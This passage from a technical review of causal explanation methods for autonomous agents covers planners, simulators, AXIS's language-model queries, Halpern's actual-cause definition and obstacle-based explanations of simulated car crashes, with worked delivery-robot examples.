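In the worst case, the time an exact search takes grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. A faster version of MeanRESP tries only a random sample of the possible changes. Nashed and colleagues prove that this version never identifies a variable as a cause when it is not one in the model, though it may miss a cause. By their bound, the probability of missing a cause with a score of 0.05 after 100 samples is at most 0.6%.

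They also ran two user studies. In one, people showed a statistically significant preference for the causal explanations over those from existing heuristic methods. The other, set in a self-driving car, examined whether the types of explanation people prefer depend on how much control they have over the car. Preference is weaker evidence than the improved predictions in the StarCraft study, because people may like an explanation that doesn't help them predict what the agent will do.

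The approach is narrow in scope, but it avoids the storeroom problem for questions about the planner's choice of action. The planner's calculation uses probabilities but involves no chance events, so the same numbers always give the same action.

For the same reason, Nashed and colleagues say their framework can explain why an agent acted but not how the action turned out. If the robot takes the short corridor and gets stuck, the value graph contains the figure 0.9 but no variable for what happened that day. The method also needs an agent that plans in this way. When a neural network implements the policy, one can still change the state factors, but there are no readable rewards or probabilities to change.

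### A simulator in place of equations

Traffic is difficult for both of these approaches because each driver reacts to the others. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a written causal model of such a system has to cover too many factors, can become unmanageably large, and may need frequent recomputing as the situation changes. Their method, CEMA, needs only a program that can simulate how the situation might continue, which planners for self-driving cars usually include.

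In one scenario, another car cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down to turn right, and the self-driving car changes lanes. A passenger asks why. CEMA rolls the situation back to a moment before the lane change and runs the simulator forward 100 times. The other drivers may have different goals in each run, and the self-driving car may or may not change lanes. CEMA then compares the runs with a lane change to the runs without one.

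The comparison produces two kinds of explanation. To explain the purpose of the action, CEMA averages each part of the reward in both groups of runs and ranks the differences. The largest difference was in travel time, which gives the answer "It will decrease the time to goal." To find causes in the surrounding traffic, CEMA describes each run by yes-or-no features, such as whether another car brakes or is slower than the self-driving car. It then fits a logistic regression, a simple formula that predicts from these features whether the lane change occurs, and ranks the features by their weights. The slower car ahead ranked near the top.

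The design follows Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people pick out causes by imagining alternatives close to what happened and noticing which factors correlate with the outcome.

### Does CEMA compute counterfactuals?

CEMA keeps the history up to the rollback, redraws every later chance event at random, and looks for runs in which the car ahead happens not to slow down. These are not counterfactuals in the strict sense, because CEMA neither infers the background variables from what happened nor sets any variable by hand.

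In the storeroom example, the robot tried door 1, which opened, and someone asks whether door 0 would have opened. If a simulator goes back to before the coin toss and repeatedly sends the robot to door 0, the door will open in about half of the runs, whichever way the coin controls the locks. The strict answer is a definite yes or a definite no, depending on how the coin controls the locks. The simulator gives a different result because it tosses the coin again, which discards the information that door 1 opened.

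There are still good reasons to redraw the random outcomes. A passenger who asks about a lane change may mainly want to know what to expect in similar traffic, and an explanation that held for only one set of random outcomes would not help much. The strict calculation also requires assumptions about chance that no experiment can confirm. CEMA's answers are best read as claims about situations like the actual one, which makes them more specific than a general tendency but less specific than a claim about the actual event.

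Relying on correlation is a more serious problem, because it can give wrong answers even about situations like the actual one. Suppose CEMA explained the delivery robot with a perfect simulator of the building and rolled back far enough for the cleaning schedule to vary. In every run, the lamp would be on exactly when the corridor was closed. A regression that predicts the route can't separate the two and may well give them equal weight, so the lamp would appear as a cause. The simulator contains the equation R = O, so switching off the lamp in a single simulated run would show that it doesn't affect the route, but CEMA doesn't run this test.

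The comparison of rewards can also mislead. Gyevnar and colleagues model it on randomised trials, where chance decides who gets the treatment, but an agent chooses its actions for reasons. Suppose a car changes lanes whenever the car ahead is slow, and never otherwise. With a slow car ahead, the trip takes 60 seconds with the lane change and would take 80 without it. With a fast car ahead, it takes 50 seconds. The runs with a lane change average 60 seconds and the runs without one average 50, so changing lanes seems to add 10 seconds when it actually saves 20. The same error made the drug look good in the records. The comparison is fair only if the agent's action in the simulated runs does not depend on circumstances like the speed of the car ahead.

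CEMA divides each run into the part before the action and the part from the action onwards. It looks for causes in both, which also makes it difficult to tell causes from effects. For example, if a driver brakes because the self-driving car has moved in front of her, her braking is correlated with the lane change, but the correlation can't show which caused the other.

Gyevnar and colleagues saw no sign of these problems in their tests. In four driving scenarios, CEMA's causes agreed with explanations that experts had written for earlier work, even when the researchers added irrelevant cars, up to 20 in one scenario, which gave 180 features to choose from. The rankings also changed little with as few as five simulated runs, or when the researchers made the predictions of other drivers' behaviour less accurate. These results suggest that CEMA tolerates noise, but they are weaker evidence that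 it avoids misleading correlations, because a correlation that comes from a common cause is just as stable.

In CEMA's user study, 54 people first wrote explanations of what the car did in the four scenarios. Another 200 people then rated explanations on a five-point scale, without always knowing which ones came from CEMA. Only the 25 best human explanations for each scenario were used, which made the comparison demanding. CEMA's explanations scored slightly higher overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. When nothing marked them as CEMA's, they scored 0.22 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

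Half of the raters answered questions about their trust in self-driving cars before seeing any explanations, and half answered afterwards. Trust was slightly but significantly higher among those who answered afterwards. They had read human explanations as well as CEMA's, so the difference can't be credited to CEMA alone. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted the cars more, but they may have trusted them before reading the explanations.

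### A language model that questions the simulator

A later system, AXIS, does intervene. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how AXIS gives a language model a description of what happened and lets it query a simulator. The model has four commands, which add a vehicle, remove one, make a vehicle do something else from a given moment, or look up what a vehicle was doing. After each simulation, the program translates the result into text, and the model drafts an explanation and selects the next query. After several rounds, the model writes a final answer.

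In the published example, the user asks why vehicle 0 changed lanes. The language model removes vehicle 1, and in the new simulation vehicle 0 stays in its lane. The model then simulates vehicle 0 keeping to its lane with vehicle 1 present, which is less safe and less efficient. It also checks vehicle 2, which seems to have had no influence. The final explanation is that vehicle 1 had moved into vehicle 0's path and was slowing it down.

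Removing vehicle 1 is a but-for test, which CEMA never performs. In the delivery robot's building, the same kind of command could switch off the lamp and leave the corridor closed. The method still falls short of a strict counterfactual because it does not hold chance fixed between the original run and the new one. It also runs only one simulation per question. If the simulated drivers behave partly at random, vehicle 0 might stay in its lane the second time by luck, and the language model would have no way to detect this. Repeating the run a few times would help guard against this problem.

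Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models in ten driving scenarios, including some with irrational drivers or hidden vehicles. Compared with the baselines, it raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% for all five models, and accuracy in predicting where a vehicle was heading by 23% for four of them. Results on predicting the next action were better than or similar to the baselines for four models, and preference ratings were better or similar for three.

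However, another language model judged the explanations, so these figures are not comparable with the ratings that people gave CEMA. Perceived correctness also measures only how correct an explanation looks to the judge. The destination predictions are more persuasive evidence because they have a right answer. Still, in the last step of AXIS, a language model summarises several simulations in its own words, and running the simulations does not guarantee that the summary is faithful to them.

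### A model learned from data or by querying the agent

The methods so far all start with a graph, a planner's equations or a simulator supplied by a person. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) set out to learn the graph as well. A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. A causal world model also records which variables influence which, so a program can follow the graph's arrows from an action to a reward and build explanations much like those for StarCraft. Yu, Ruan and Xing report that their model remained accurate enough for the agent to use in its own learning, although making a model explanatory often reduces its accuracy.

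Learning the graph is easier from an agent's time-ordered steps than from unordered records, because causes come before their effects. An arrow between one step and the next can point only forwards, so the program only has to find which arrows exist. A common test is whether a variable still helps to predict the next step once all the other current variables and the action are known. If it doesn't, the program leaves the arrow out.

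This works only if the data include all the important common causes and enough variety. The robot's log has too little variety. Once either the lamp or the corridor is known, the other adds nothing to a prediction of the route, so the test would leave out both arrows, including the correct one. An agent that experiments during training has better data about its own actions, since it has tried different ones in similar states. But it may never have seen the lamp and the corridor vary separately. Like the StarCraft model, a world model describes what actions do, so explaining a choice still requires the policy or an assumption about it.

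If the log lacks the right cases, a simulator can supply them. In *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, Verma and Srivastava (2021) have the agent carry out sequences of instructions in a simulator and answer queries about what happened. A program uses the answers to build a model of the agent's actions that a user can read. For the delivery robot, a query might test whether it can take the short corridor when the corridor is open and the lamp is on. If the robot gets through, the lamp doesn't stop it. The log can't show this because that combination never occurs in the building.

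Verma and Srivastava show that such queries are enough to derive a model efficiently when the setting is stationary, fully observable and deterministic. In a deterministic setting, one failed attempt is conclusive because the robot can't have failed by chance. If the setting is fully observable, no hidden condition can have caused the failure. If it is stationary, meaning that its rules stay the same, the program can combine answers collected at different times. Most robots that work among people don't fully meet any of these conditions.

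A model of this kind is useful for finding out what the agent can do and what would follow. Instructing a robot to take the short corridor can test whether it could have taken that route, but not whether it would have, because the instruction replaces the robot's own choice. To learn what the robot would choose, researchers have to change its situation and let it decide, as Déletang and colleagues did with their mazes.

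### The four routes compared

| Route | What it assumes | Main cost | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-drawn graph with fitted equations (Madumal and colleagues) | A correct graph, a small set of separate actions, and an agent that chooses what the model rates best | An expert's time for the graph; fitting the equations took seconds | What an action was for, and why the agent did not take another |
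| The planner's calculation (Nashed and colleagues) | An agent that plans with a known decision process; a limited number of steps for exact results | Exponential time in the worst case, less with sampling; a new value graph for each state | Which features of the situation, rewards or probabilities led to the choice, but not why it turned out as it did |
| A simulator (CEMA and AXIS) | A realistic simulator; for CEMA, also correlations that reflect causes | Building the simulator, then 100 runs per question for CEMA or several rounds with a language model for AXIS | Which aims and which other agents mattered in situations like this one; with AXIS, also what happens if a vehicle is absent or acts differently |
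| Learning from data or queries | From data: all common causes recorded, and enough variety. By queries: a stationary, fully observable and deterministic setting | Large and varied records, or an agent that can carry out test instructions in a simulator | What the agent's actions lead to and, with queries, what it is able to do; why it chose an action only if the policy is known too |

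## Explanations by what was present or absent, and when they suffice

The four routes are meant to capture how an agent chooses or how its world works. A developer investigating one crash may need much less. If she only wants to know which obstacles on the track led to it, she can list them, mark each as present or absent, and rerun the simulator with some removed. She first needs a definition of "led to", because the but-for test finds no cause when two events were each enough to cause the crash.

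### What counts as a cause of one event

Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause has three versions. Halpern published the latest and simplest, which he calls the modified definition, in 2015. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses this version.

Let M be a causal model and u the values of its background variables on the occasion in question. X is a variable or a group of variables, x is the value X actually had, and φ is the outcome. The notation (M, u) ⊨ means that whatever follows is true in this model on this occasion. Interventions go in square brackets, and ¬ means "not". Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

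1. Both the cause and the outcome happened: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
2. Changing X would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables frozen at the values they actually had. In symbols, there are other values x′ for X, and a set of variables H (which may be empty) with actual values h, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, H ← h] ¬φ.
3. Nothing in X is superfluous: no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

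If X is a single variable and H is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. The definition freezes the variables in H to handle cases of preemption such as Suzy and Billy's. The third condition prevents adding irrelevant events to a cause. Without it, as Halpern remarks, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

In the case of the two arsonists, the fire still happens if one match is removed and the other is frozen at its actual value, "dropped". The cause is therefore the pair, and Halpern calls each match part of a cause. If the fire had needed both matches, each would have been a cause by itself. The two older versions of the definition count each match as a cause in both situations, because they let the analyst suppose that the other match wasn't dropped. Many researchers still use "cause" for a part of a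 cause.

Halpern bases his case for his definition on how well it handles examples, because he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

Freezing makes causes laborious to find, because there are many sets of variables one might freeze. This search is unnecessary in a flat model, where all the candidate causes are causally independent and act directly on the outcome. Chockler and Halpern call variables causally independent if setting some of them never changes the others. The frozen candidates would therefore have kept their values anyway, so an actual cause is just a set of candidates whose change alters the outcome and which contains no smaller set that would also do so.

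### A crash as a list of obstacles

Elimelech and colleagues build a flat model of this kind for a simulated self-driving car. The car scans the track with a laser sensor, and a neural network turns the scans into steering and acceleration. The car must reach the end of the track without hitting anything, but in one run it crashes.

The model of that crash has a variable for each obstacle, which is 1 if the obstacle is on the track and 0 if not. It also has one outcome variable, F (for "same failure"), which is 1 if a rerun ends in the same failure as the original run and 0 if not.

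One finds the value of F for a given set of obstacles by putting those obstacles on the simulated track and running the car, without writing down an equation. In effect, the equation is a table with one row for each combination of obstacles (64 rows for six obstacles, 32,768 for 15), and each run fills in one row. The neural network remains a black box, so an explanation from this model can identify the obstacles that mattered, but not how the network used its observations of them.

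The design comes from image classification. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024), the elements are pixels, which are either visible or blacked out, and the outcome is whether the classifier still gives the original label. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, but blacking one out doesn't change the colour of the others, so the pixels are causally independent. Obstacles are also causally independent, because removing one from the track doesn't move the others.

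### Enough for the crash, or needed for it

The model has two natural starting points. Write u₁ for the original scene, with every obstacle present, and u₀ for the empty track.

A **sufficient explanation** is a set S of obstacles that reproduces the same crash when they alone are on the track: (M, u₀) ⊨ [S ← 1] (F = 1). A **necessary explanation** is a set N of obstacles whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome: (M, u₁) ⊨ [N ← 0] (F = 0). Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no proper subset has the same effect. By the argument about freezing, a necessary explanation in this model is the same as an actual cause.

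The crash with numbered obstacles that Yaacov and colleagues use as their example shows how the two differ.

| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| all of them | yes |
| only 3, 5 and 6 | yes |
| only 1, 5 and 6 | yes |
| all except 3 | yes |
| all except 1 and 3 | no |
| only 1 and 3 | no |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Obstacles 1 and 3 together are a necessary explanation, although they don't produce the crash by themselves.

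A developer who wants to reproduce the failure needs a sufficient explanation, which lists obstacles to keep, while someone who wants to avoid it needs a necessary explanation, which lists obstacles to remove. For example, if either of two lit matches is enough to burn down a forest, knowing that one is enough doesn't tell a forester how to save the forest, because the other would still burn it down.

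Here, "avoid" (F = 0) means only that the original failure did not recur. The car may have reached the end of the track or hit something else.

The **degree of responsibility** grades the elements. Chockler and Halpern introduced it in *Responsibility and Blame* with the example of an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of her voters could have changed the result alone. If she wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote became decisive. The degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make an element decisive, so each of her voters has degree 1 in the close election and 1/6 in the landslide. In a flat model, an element's degree equals one divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it, or 0 if no necessary explanation does. The measure ignores intentions, so "responsibility" has no moral sense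 here.

In the example, obstacles 1 and 3 each have a degree of 1/2. Obstacle 6 has a degree of 1 because the car hits it, and this particular crash can't happen without it. That is correct but unhelpful, so in their experiments Yaacov and colleagues keep the obstacle the car hit in place and look for explanations among the others. Obstacle 5 belongs to both of the known sufficient explanations, so removing it alone might also prevent the crash. The runs in the table don't show whether it would, because there could be a third sufficient explanation that doesn't include obstacle 5.

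### What an empty track leaves out

Yaacov and colleagues' formal definition tests a sufficient explanation only on an otherwise empty track, although they informally describe such an explanation as enough for the failure "even if all other elements are changed or removed". With obstacles 3, 5 and 6 in place, a new obstacle near the start might make the car take a different line and miss all three.

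Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show that adding more of an image can undo a classifier's label. A small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug was enough for a network to output "ladybug". When they added a few more pixels from the same photograph, the output changed to a young newt, although the output for the whole photograph was "ladybug". They call a classifier monotonic if adding more of the original never undoes the label in this way. Image classifiers are not monotonic, and there is no obvious reason why a neural network that steers a car should be.

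So a sufficient explanation is a good place to start when generating new failures, but every new scene still needs its own run. Kelly and Chockler also define a much stricter kind of explanation, which must produce the original answer whichever of the other pixels are visible. That would justify the informal description, but checking it directly for a set of three obstacles out of 15 would take 4,096 runs.

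If adding obstacles never prevents a crash, every sufficient explanation shares at least one obstacle with every necessary one. If they shared none, removing the necessary set would prevent the crash, but the whole sufficient set would still be on the track and would cause it, which is a contradiction. In the example, the shared obstacle is 3 for the first sufficient explanation and 1 for the second.

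### Corrections for a drive that unfolds in time

Unlike a classifier, which labels a whole image at once, a car sees the track bit by bit, and each thing it sees can change everything it does afterwards. Elimelech and colleagues argue that using the image method unchanged would therefore produce wrong explanations, and they make three corrections to it.

**Global parameters stay fixed.** The track's curve and width affect the whole drive and can't be removed like an obstacle. They also determine where the obstacles go, since each obstacle's position is relative to the track. A flat model can't represent that dependence, so the track becomes part of the background. Every explanation that attributes a crash to obstacles is therefore implicitly conditional on the track.

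**Only obstacles that the car observed can be part of an explanation.** If the car crashes early, the obstacles near the finish did not contribute to the crash. They must still stay in the model, because without an obstacle near the start, the car may drive further or take another line and reach them, and they can then affect whether the same crash recurs. Elimelech and colleagues' exhaustive search, as written, switches only the observed obstacles on and off, so the track in the sufficiency test is empty only if the car had observed everything on it.

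**The outcome has to identify the failure.** In one illustration by Elimelech and colleagues, the car still crashes after the second obstacle is removed, but in a different place. If the outcome variable recorded only "crashed" or "did not crash", the second obstacle would seem irrelevant to the original crash. Comparing whole trajectories is too strict, because the slightest change to the scene shifts the trajectory a little, so no rerun would ever count as the same. The user has to choose something in between. Elimelech and colleagues group crashes by the obstacle that the car hits.

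This choice affects which causes the analysis finds. In Halpern's forest fire example, either of two fire sources is enough to burn the forest. Each source is only part of a cause if the model records just whether the forest burned, but it is a cause by itself if the model also records whether the fire started from one source or both. The developer should therefore decide what counts as the same crash before the search begins, because otherwise she can get a different explanation by changing the groups.

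### Searching for an explanation

Trying every combination of obstacles is safe but slow, and Kelly and Chockler prove that finding explanations of these kinds is computationally hard in general. Elimelech and colleagues therefore use estimates of responsibility to guide the search for a sufficient explanation:

1. Remove random groups of observed obstacles from the original scene, and run the simulator once for each group.
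2. Whenever the crash changes, record the group. Discard any recorded group that contains a smaller recorded one.
3. Give each obstacle a score of one divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that contains it.
4. Clear the track and put the obstacles back one at a time, highest score first, until the original crash recurs.
5. If a minimal answer is wanted, try every combination of the obstacles now on the track and keep the smallest that reproduces the crash.

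Scoring obstacles by whether the crash depends on them is a reasonable way to look for a sufficient set, because the two kinds of explanation overlap. If removing one obstacle alone prevents the crash, and adding obstacles never undoes a crash, then every sufficient explanation must contain that obstacle, so the search should restore it first. An obstacle that matters only together with five others is easier to leave out.

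They tested the method on 32 crashes, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. The table gives medians for runs with 200 random removals in the first step.

| Obstacles | Runs, exhaustive search | Runs, guided search | Runs, guided without step 5 | Explanation size, exhaustive and guided | Explanation size without step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 | 205 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 | 206 | 2.5 | 6 |
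| 12 | 1,024 | 335 | 207 | 3 | 7 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 | 207 | 3 | 7.5 |

With 15 obstacles, guided search found explanations of the same median size as exhaustive search with about a third as many runs. With six or nine obstacles, the random removals alone took more runs than exhaustive search. With only 100 removals, guided search at 15 obstacles needed a median of 1,261 runs, more than exhaustive search. A poor ranking puts too many obstacles on the track in step 4, and step 5 then has to try all their combinations.

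These figures somewhat overstate the guided search's advantage. The exhaustive search in this comparison runs every combination of the observed obstacles, so its number of runs is always a power of two. The median for eight crashes is the midpoint between the fourth and the fifth. For a median of 1,152, those two must be 256 and 2,048 runs, which correspond to 8 and 11 observed obstacles. A better exhaustive search would try small sets first and stop at the first success. With 11 observed obstacles, it would find a three-obstacle explanation within 232 runs, fewer than the guided search's 399.

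The later experiments of Yaacov and colleagues are better evidence, because here the exhaustive search does try small sets before large ones and stops when it succeeds. The researchers look for necessary explanations, so their guided search removes obstacles from the original scene, highest score first, until the outcome changes. It then drops from the removed set any obstacles that turn out not to matter. They used two driving simulators, LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive, with 15 track layouts and 15 to 19 obstacles. This gave 75 settings with 20 crashes each, and in every crash the car had observed all the obstacles.

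With just 50 random removals, guided search needed fewer runs in all 75 settings. The reduction varied widely. On one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, the number of runs fell from 300 to 66, but on the curved MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles it fell only from 340 to 324. On the hardest tracks, both methods needed more than 2,000 runs.

Yaacov and colleagues guarantee that their algorithm returns a necessary explanation, however bad the scores are, because in the worst case it removes every obstacle and the crash disappears. But in their experiments, the obstacle that the car hit stays on the track, so the guarantee holds only if the car can avoid that obstacle when no other obstacles remain. A controller trained to avoid collisions should usually manage this, but it is an extra assumption.

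### From an explanation to a repair

A necessary explanation shows a developer which obstacles to change. Yaacov and colleagues test whether this helps in finding a counterfactual scene, which avoids the failure while staying as close as possible to the original scene. Their method uses a third of its simulator runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to randomly change the obstacles in one of them, leaving all other obstacles unchanged.

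They compare it with two alternatives, DeCaF and random search. DeCaF, from *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026), learns a predictor from passing and failing runs and uses it to search for a passing scene near the failure. They use whichever of its six configurations had the best success rate in DeCaF's own tests. Random search makes random changes to the whole scene and returns the closest resulting scene that avoids the failure.

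In LiteRacer, the validity rates say little in favour of explanations. With 400 runs per crash, the method based on necessary explanations always succeeded, but so did random search. DeCaF failed occasionally. MetaDrive was harder, especially with a small budget. With 100 runs per crash, and averaged over 15 to 19 obstacles, the methods succeeded this often:

| MetaDrive track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
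|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 87% | 59% | 74% |
| Straight | 74% | 27% | 38% |
| Mixed | 80% | 54% | 60% |

The advantage is largest on the straight track, where random search rarely found a repair. Success here means avoiding the observed failure, so a scene where the car crashes in a different way might also count.

The method based on necessary explanations also kept the repaired scenes closer to the originals. At 400 runs, it had the smallest average distance in 74 of the 75 settings, counting only crashes for which all three methods succeeded. This partly follows from how the method works, since moving two obstacles and leaving the other 13 alone tends to keep a scene close to the original, but it is also the practical benefit of knowing which two to move. The method took about as long as random search, while DeCaF was slower throughout.

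All of these tests ran in simulators, and none involved people reading the explanations. They show that present-or-absent explanations can guide a search for repairs, but not whether they would help a developer or passenger understand the crash better.

### When present or absent is enough

The assumptions and corrections in this work imply that a simple Boolean explanation is enough for a task of many steps if five conditions hold.

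1. **The elements can be removed separately.** Each element needs a neutral setting, such as absence for an obstacle or black for a pixel, and removing one must leave the others as they were. Parked cars pass this test. Moving cars usually fail it, because drivers react to one another.
2. **The environment is fixed.** The obstacles stand still during the run, the track keeps its shape, and the controller is the same one that crashed. If somebody widens the track or retrains the network, the explanation may no longer hold and needs new runs.
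3. **The run is repeatable.** The same scene has to produce the same result every time. Both groups assume that the scene is the only source of variation. Otherwise a crash might disappear after an obstacle is removed simply because the car was luckier. A cheap check is to rerun the original scene several times before removing anything.
4. **The outcome is well defined.** There must be a rule for deciding whether a rerun ended in the same failure, which is neither so broad that it lumps different crashes together nor so narrow that no rerun can match.
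5. **Presence matters more than degree.** It must be informative to say that an obstacle was there, without saying exactly where it stood or how large it was. To check, one can shift the obstacle slightly instead of removing it. If the crash disappears, the position matters as well. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) addresses failures in which the amount of something is what counts.

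The fifth condition is easy to overlook because the search returns an answer whether or not the condition holds. Yaacov and colleagues' repairs change the positions of obstacles, and they often work. In scenes where they do, "obstacle 3 was present" is shorthand for "obstacle 3 was in that particular position".

The first condition limits what the method can explain about the delivery robot's late parcel. If the candidates are the warning lamp and a barrier across the short corridor, someone can remove either without the other, and the method correctly picks out the barrier. The cleaning schedule can't be a candidate as well, because cancelling the cleaning would also remove the barrier. A flat model would keep the barrier in place even with the cleaning cancelled, and so would wrongly leave the cleaning out of the explanation.

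## Where simple Boolean explanations fail in tasks of several steps

Yes-or-no explanations can mislead in three situations, for different reasons. A task may go wrong gradually, as a delivery can, rather than at one moment, as in a crash. One fault may stop a robot before it meets a second fault that would have stopped it anyway. And some actions make sense only because of what they allow the robot to do later.

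### Delays that add up

Suppose the delivery robot has 7 minutes to spare. It waits 4 minutes for a door, 4 for a lift and 4 behind a trolley, so the parcel is late. A flat model has a yes-or-no variable for each delay, and L is 1 if the delays add up to more than 7 minutes.

| Delays present | Minutes lost | Late? |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 12 | yes |
| any two | 8 | yes |
| any one | 4 | no |

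No single delay is a but-for cause, since removing one leaves 8 minutes. Any two delays are a necessary explanation, because removing both leaves only 4 minutes, and also a sufficient one, because they add up to 8 minutes by themselves. Each delay therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

All of this is correct. Insisting on a single cause would be a mistake, as would concluding from three failed but-for tests that none of the delays mattered.

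The yes-or-no model gets amounts wrong. The robot overran by 5 minutes, so halving all three delays, which would have saved 6 minutes, would have got the parcel there on time. The model can't represent half a delay, so its smallest remedy is to remove two delays completely, which saves 8 minutes.

Responsibility also depends on how finely the robot's log divides the lost time. If the log records one delay of 12 minutes, its degree of responsibility is 1. If it records the same 12 minutes as six delays of 2 minutes, at least three of them must be removed, and each has a degree of 1/3. With twelve delays of 1 minute, each has a degree of 1/5. The delivery is the same in every case, so these fractions are not shares of the blame.

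### Measuring how much would have to change

*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* proposes a measure that takes amounts into account. The user first chooses a distance d between two scenes, such as how far the obstacles have moved. An element's distance-weighted degree of responsibility is then

1 / (1 + d),

where d is the distance from the original scene to the nearest change that involves the element and alters the outcome. If there is no such change, the degree is 0.

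The measure also needs a new definition of a cause. Halpern's third condition rules out a set of variables if a smaller part of it would also change the outcome. The new condition rules out the set only if a part of it would change the outcome *with a smaller distance*.

With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest change that gets the parcel there on time takes 1 minute 40 seconds off each of the three delays. Its distance is √(3 × (5/3)²), or about 2.9. Taking 2½ minutes off just two delays has a distance of about 3.5. The three delays together are therefore a distance-weighted cause, but they are not a cause under Halpern's definition, because changing two is enough. Each delay has a degree of 1/(1 + 2.9), or about 0.26.

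The number 0.26 means little by itself. If the log were in seconds, the distance would be 173 and the degree 0.006. The measure is useful for ranking elements that have the same units, but a ranking that mixes minutes with metres would depend on the choice of units. (The researchers describe the ordinary degree of responsibility as the special case where distance counts the changed variables. By their formula, a but-for cause would then score 1/2 and not 1, so only the ranking carries over.)

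The main example is a simulated car crash whose only sufficient explanation consists of obstacles 7, 8 and 9. Removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the crash, so all five have an ordinary degree of 1. Their distance-weighted degrees, estimated from 200 random changes to the scene, differ.

| Obstacle | Ordinary degree | Distance-weighted degree | In the sufficient explanation? |
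|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | no |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | no |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 | yes |
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | yes |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 | yes |

Converted back into distances, the smallest successful change involving obstacle 8 was about 0.11, compared with 1.78 for obstacle 0, so the crash was very sensitive to obstacle 8's position.

The example also confirms that adding obstacles can undo a crash. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 cause the crash by themselves, but removing only obstacle 0 from the full scene prevents it, even though those three remain. An obstacle can therefore be a but-for cause without belonging to any sufficient explanation.

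To estimate the degrees, a program moves randomly chosen obstacles by random amounts and runs the scenes in order of their distance from the original. When the outcome changes, each obstacle that moved gets a score of 1/(1 + d), unless it already has a higher one. The program ignores a change if moving only some of those obstacles had already altered the outcome. It then searches for a sufficient explanation much as in the work of Elimelech and colleagues.

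The distance-weighted ranking consistently needed fewer simulator runs, often far fewer, to find an explanation than the older ranking, which relies on removing obstacles. The comparison used 12 tracks in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, with 10 to 14 obstacles and 20 crashes for each combination.

A further test measured how early each ranking completes *all* the sufficient explanations of a crash. The researchers added obstacles in ranked order, recorded the fraction of explanations complete at each point, and took the area under the resulting curve, so a higher score means earlier completion. Across the LiteRacer settings, the average rose from 0.16 to 0.33. The gains in MetaDrive were less even, and with 10 obstacles they were small or absent.

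| MetaDrive track | 10 obstacles, removal | 10 obstacles, distance | 14 obstacles, removal | 14 obstacles, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Straight | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Mixed | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Distance weighting was never worse across the 75 settings, which is good evidence that the new method ranks obstacles better. The reason is less clear, because the new method both moves obstacles instead of removing them and weights the changes by distance, and the tests do not separate the two. The explanation is still a list of obstacles at their original positions. The distances guide the search but are not included in it, so someone who wants to know how far obstacle 8 would have had to move must look at the recorded runs.

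### A fault that never got its chance

On another day, the robot's gripper jams as it picks up a parcel, and the robot stalls. The lift further along the route is also blocked, so the robot would have stalled there if the gripper had worked. Let F1 be 1 if the gripper jams and F2 be 1 if the lift is blocked.

A flat model has the single equation L = F1 or F2, in which the two faults are symmetrical. Either fault is enough to make the parcel late, so neither is a but-for cause, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But the robot never reached the lift. This is preemption, as in the Suzy and Billy example, and the remedy is again to add variables for the intermediate steps.

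| Variable | What the value 1 stands for | Equation | Value that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | the gripper jams | none | 1 |
| F2 | the lift is blocked | none | 1 |
| S1 | the robot stalls because of the gripper | S1 = F1 | 1 |
| S2 | the robot stalls at the lift | S2 = F2 and not S1 | 0 |
| L | the parcel is late | L = S1 or S2 | 1 |

Under Halpern's definition, the gripper fault is a cause by itself, because setting F1 to 0 while freezing S2 at its actual value, 0, makes both S1 and L 0. The blocked lift is not a cause, because setting F2 to 0 leaves S1 and L at 1, even if other variables are frozen at their actual values. It is not part of a cause either, because any set of variables that includes F2 and can be changed to make L 0 has a smaller subset that is enough to do so.

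All five variables are binary, so the problem with the first model was its flat graph. Allowing more values for F1 and F2 would not have helped.

The test describes an absurd situation, in which the lift is blocked and the gripper works, yet the robot does not stall at the lift. The situation need not be possible, because the test is meant to find what caused a past delay, not to predict a delivery. It blocks the path from the lift to the late parcel, which played no part that day, to check whether the delay came through the path from the gripper.

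The objection matters for what the robot should tell people. The parcel was late because the gripper jammed, but it would still have been late if an engineer had repaired only the gripper. Someone who wants to prevent the delay needs to know about both faults, both of which the flat model gave.

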